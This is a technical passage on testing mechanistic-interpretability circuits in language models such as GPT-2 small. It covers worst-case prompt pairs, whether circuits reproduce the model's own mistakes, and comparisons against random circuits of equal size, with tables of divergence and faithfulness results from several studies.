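A circuit can score well on average but fail on a group of prompts. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), an early study of this problem, looked for the pairs on which three published circuits differed most from the full model, as measured by KL divergence, which is zero if two probability distributions are identical. If the model is certain of a name, a divergence of 0.59 means the circuit gives that name a probability of about 55 per cent, and 5.15 means about 0.6 per cent.

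The evaluation used a million pairs for each task, with prompts paired in two ways. In the first, pairs followed the original datasets, so an IOI prompt and its counterfactual had the same object and place. In the second, any counterfactual could be paired with any clean prompt.

| Task | Matched partner: mean | Matched partner: largest | Any partner: mean | Any partner: largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
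| IOI | 0.59 | 8.83 | 5.15 | 14.64 |
| Python documentation | 1.38 | 9.97 | 3.91 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 0.08 | 0.60 | 2.09 | 5.31 |

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso consider the unmatched test fair because the published explanation of IOI assigns no role to the object or place. However, edges that carry only information about the object score zero when both prompts in a pair have the same object. The large rise in divergence therefore shows how much the circuit's success depends on what its pairs held constant.

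Grouping a circuit's worst prompt pairs by object, length or counterfactual can suggest a nuisance variable to test on new prompts. Even with matched partners, the IOI circuit failed badly on some ordinary prompts. For one that ended "Rachel gave a kiss to", the model correctly chose "Brandon" but the circuit chose "Rachel". The circuit did especially poorly with "kiss" and "necklace", two of only eight objects in the dataset. In the unmatched documentation task, seven of the ten worst pairs had the same counterfactual, which contained a parameter called "file". That task's circuit often predicted "file" although the clean prompt did not contain it.

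With only 59 independent pairs, there is a 95 per cent chance that the largest divergence is at least as high as the true 95th percentile. Ranking pairs by faithfulness would be misleading because of the tiny denominators described earlier. For one agreement prompt, Wu and colleagues found that faithfulness was 0.27 away from its ideal value of 1 with a 31-edge circuit and about 80 away with a larger one. Divergence, or the absolute gap between the circuit's and the model's logit differences, avoids this problem.

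### The model's mistakes

Averages can also hide how a circuit behaves on prompts that the model gets wrong. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, measured how often circuits reproduce a model's mistakes as well as its correct answers. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 IOI prompts. The table shows the results for four circuits when average activations replaced everything outside them. Edge Pruning is a method that learns which edges to remove.

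| IOI circuit | Size | Faithfulness | Correct answers reproduced | Mistakes reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' | 26 heads | 0.96 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 1.17 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 0.99 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | about 260 edges | 1.49 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

This test compares only two names, so a circuit that does not reproduce the model's mistake gives the right answer. Each of these circuits therefore answers correctly on most of the prompts that the model gets wrong.

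This comparison is itself confounded by the strength of the model's preference. Models tend to make mistakes when their preference is weak, and a small disturbance can reverse a weak preference whether or not it is right. Zhang and colleagues therefore matched prompts the model answered correctly with prompts it answered incorrectly, using the difference in score between its top two answers. For one Llama circuit on difficult science questions, agreement was 80.0 per cent on all correct answers, 54.9 per cent on mistakes, and 46.7 per cent on the matched correct answers, so weak preferences explain the whole gap in agreement here. On IOI, a gap remained for every circuit after matching.

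To find out what the IOI circuit lacked, researchers added 63 attention outputs to it at particular token positions. On 26,000 new prompts, the share of the model's mistakes that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2 to 75.1 per cent, while agreement on correct answers fell by 0.4 points. Random additions with the same structure reproduced 17 to 41 per cent of the mistakes. A constant bias towards the repeated name, set to give the same agreement on correct answers, reproduced 20 per cent.

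The enlarged circuit reproduced 137 mistakes that the original had missed, and many of them again depended on the object. Replacing the information the enlarged circuit drew from the object word with information from "snack" corrected 107 of the 137 answers. Much of the object's influence passed through the S-Inhibition Heads, which were already in the published circuit. This result fits the failures on "kiss" and "necklace". IOI datasets should therefore sometimes vary the object within pairs.

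A circuit can also reproduce mistakes for the wrong reason. In a separate experiment with ACDC, shifting the output towards the repeated name reproduced at least as many mistakes as using replacement values from prompts the model got wrong. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat reproducing mistakes as a necessary but not sufficient test of a circuit.

### Random circuits of equal size

Any large enough part of a model will reproduce some of the model's behaviour, so *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) compares a circuit with random ones, usually of the same size. It tests whether the circuit is more faithful than a chosen share of them, and whether removing it does more damage than removing a random circuit. If a circuit beats all 100 random circuits in a sample, one can be 95 per cent confident that it is better than at least 97 per cent of all such circuits.

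The random-circuit baseline varies by task and circuit size, so it has to be measured. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies how models process whether something is alive, circuits with a faithfulness of about 0.85 outscored random ones by 86 to 94 percentage points, so the random circuits scored close to zero. Wu and Barez found that random circuits scored 0.1 to 0.2 on two sets of exam questions. Seth and colleagues report that an IOI circuit in Gemma-2-2B had a perfect patching score, but its logit difference was only 1.2 times that of a random selection of equal size.

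Random edges often form no connected path to the output, so they are easy to outperform. Li and Subramani used a harder comparison, drawing random components with the same mix of heads and MLPs as the circuit. As in transfer tests, the researcher should keep only the selected edges. The direction of the difference also matters. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) describes a candidate circuit whose removal did less harm than random removals, by 5.6 standard deviations.

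A confounded circuit will usually pass this test, because the search chose its edges for their effect on the flawed pairs. Higher faithfulness also doesn't always identify the better of two circuits. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits of equal size found by the same method, on a benchmark with known reference circuits. Faithfulness ranked the two circuits in the wrong order in 2.5 to 16.2 per cent of comparisons, depending on the method.

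### Which tests to run first

Comparing the circuit with random ones and inspecting the worst pairs require no new prompts, so it makes sense to start with them. Checking the model's mistakes is just as simple if there are enough of them, but 1,000 IOI prompts would contain only about nine. The next step is to test the circuit with a better-matched counterfactual, which requires new partner prompts but no new search. Answer-preserving edits require changing both prompts. Nuisance-only discovery takes the most work because every suspected variable needs its own pairs and search, but it is the most direct way to find edges that do not belong in the circuit.

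The researcher should withdraw a circuit that does no better than random circuits of the same size and composition. They should also withdraw one that beats random circuits on the original pairs but not on well-matched ones, because its apparent success then came from the mismatch. If faithfulness falls from 0.85 to 0.40 on matched pairs while random circuits score 0.10, the circuit has captured part of the mechanism. The best remedy is then to search again on the matched pairs. Until that is done, the researcher should name the circuit after its original contrast, such as "harmful commands versus harmless questions", and should do the same if many of its edges respond to sentence form alone. If the circuit fails on one template, on certain objects or on prompts the model gets wrong, the researcher should narrow the claim, for example to "the circuit for IOI prompts that GPT-2 small answers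 correctly".
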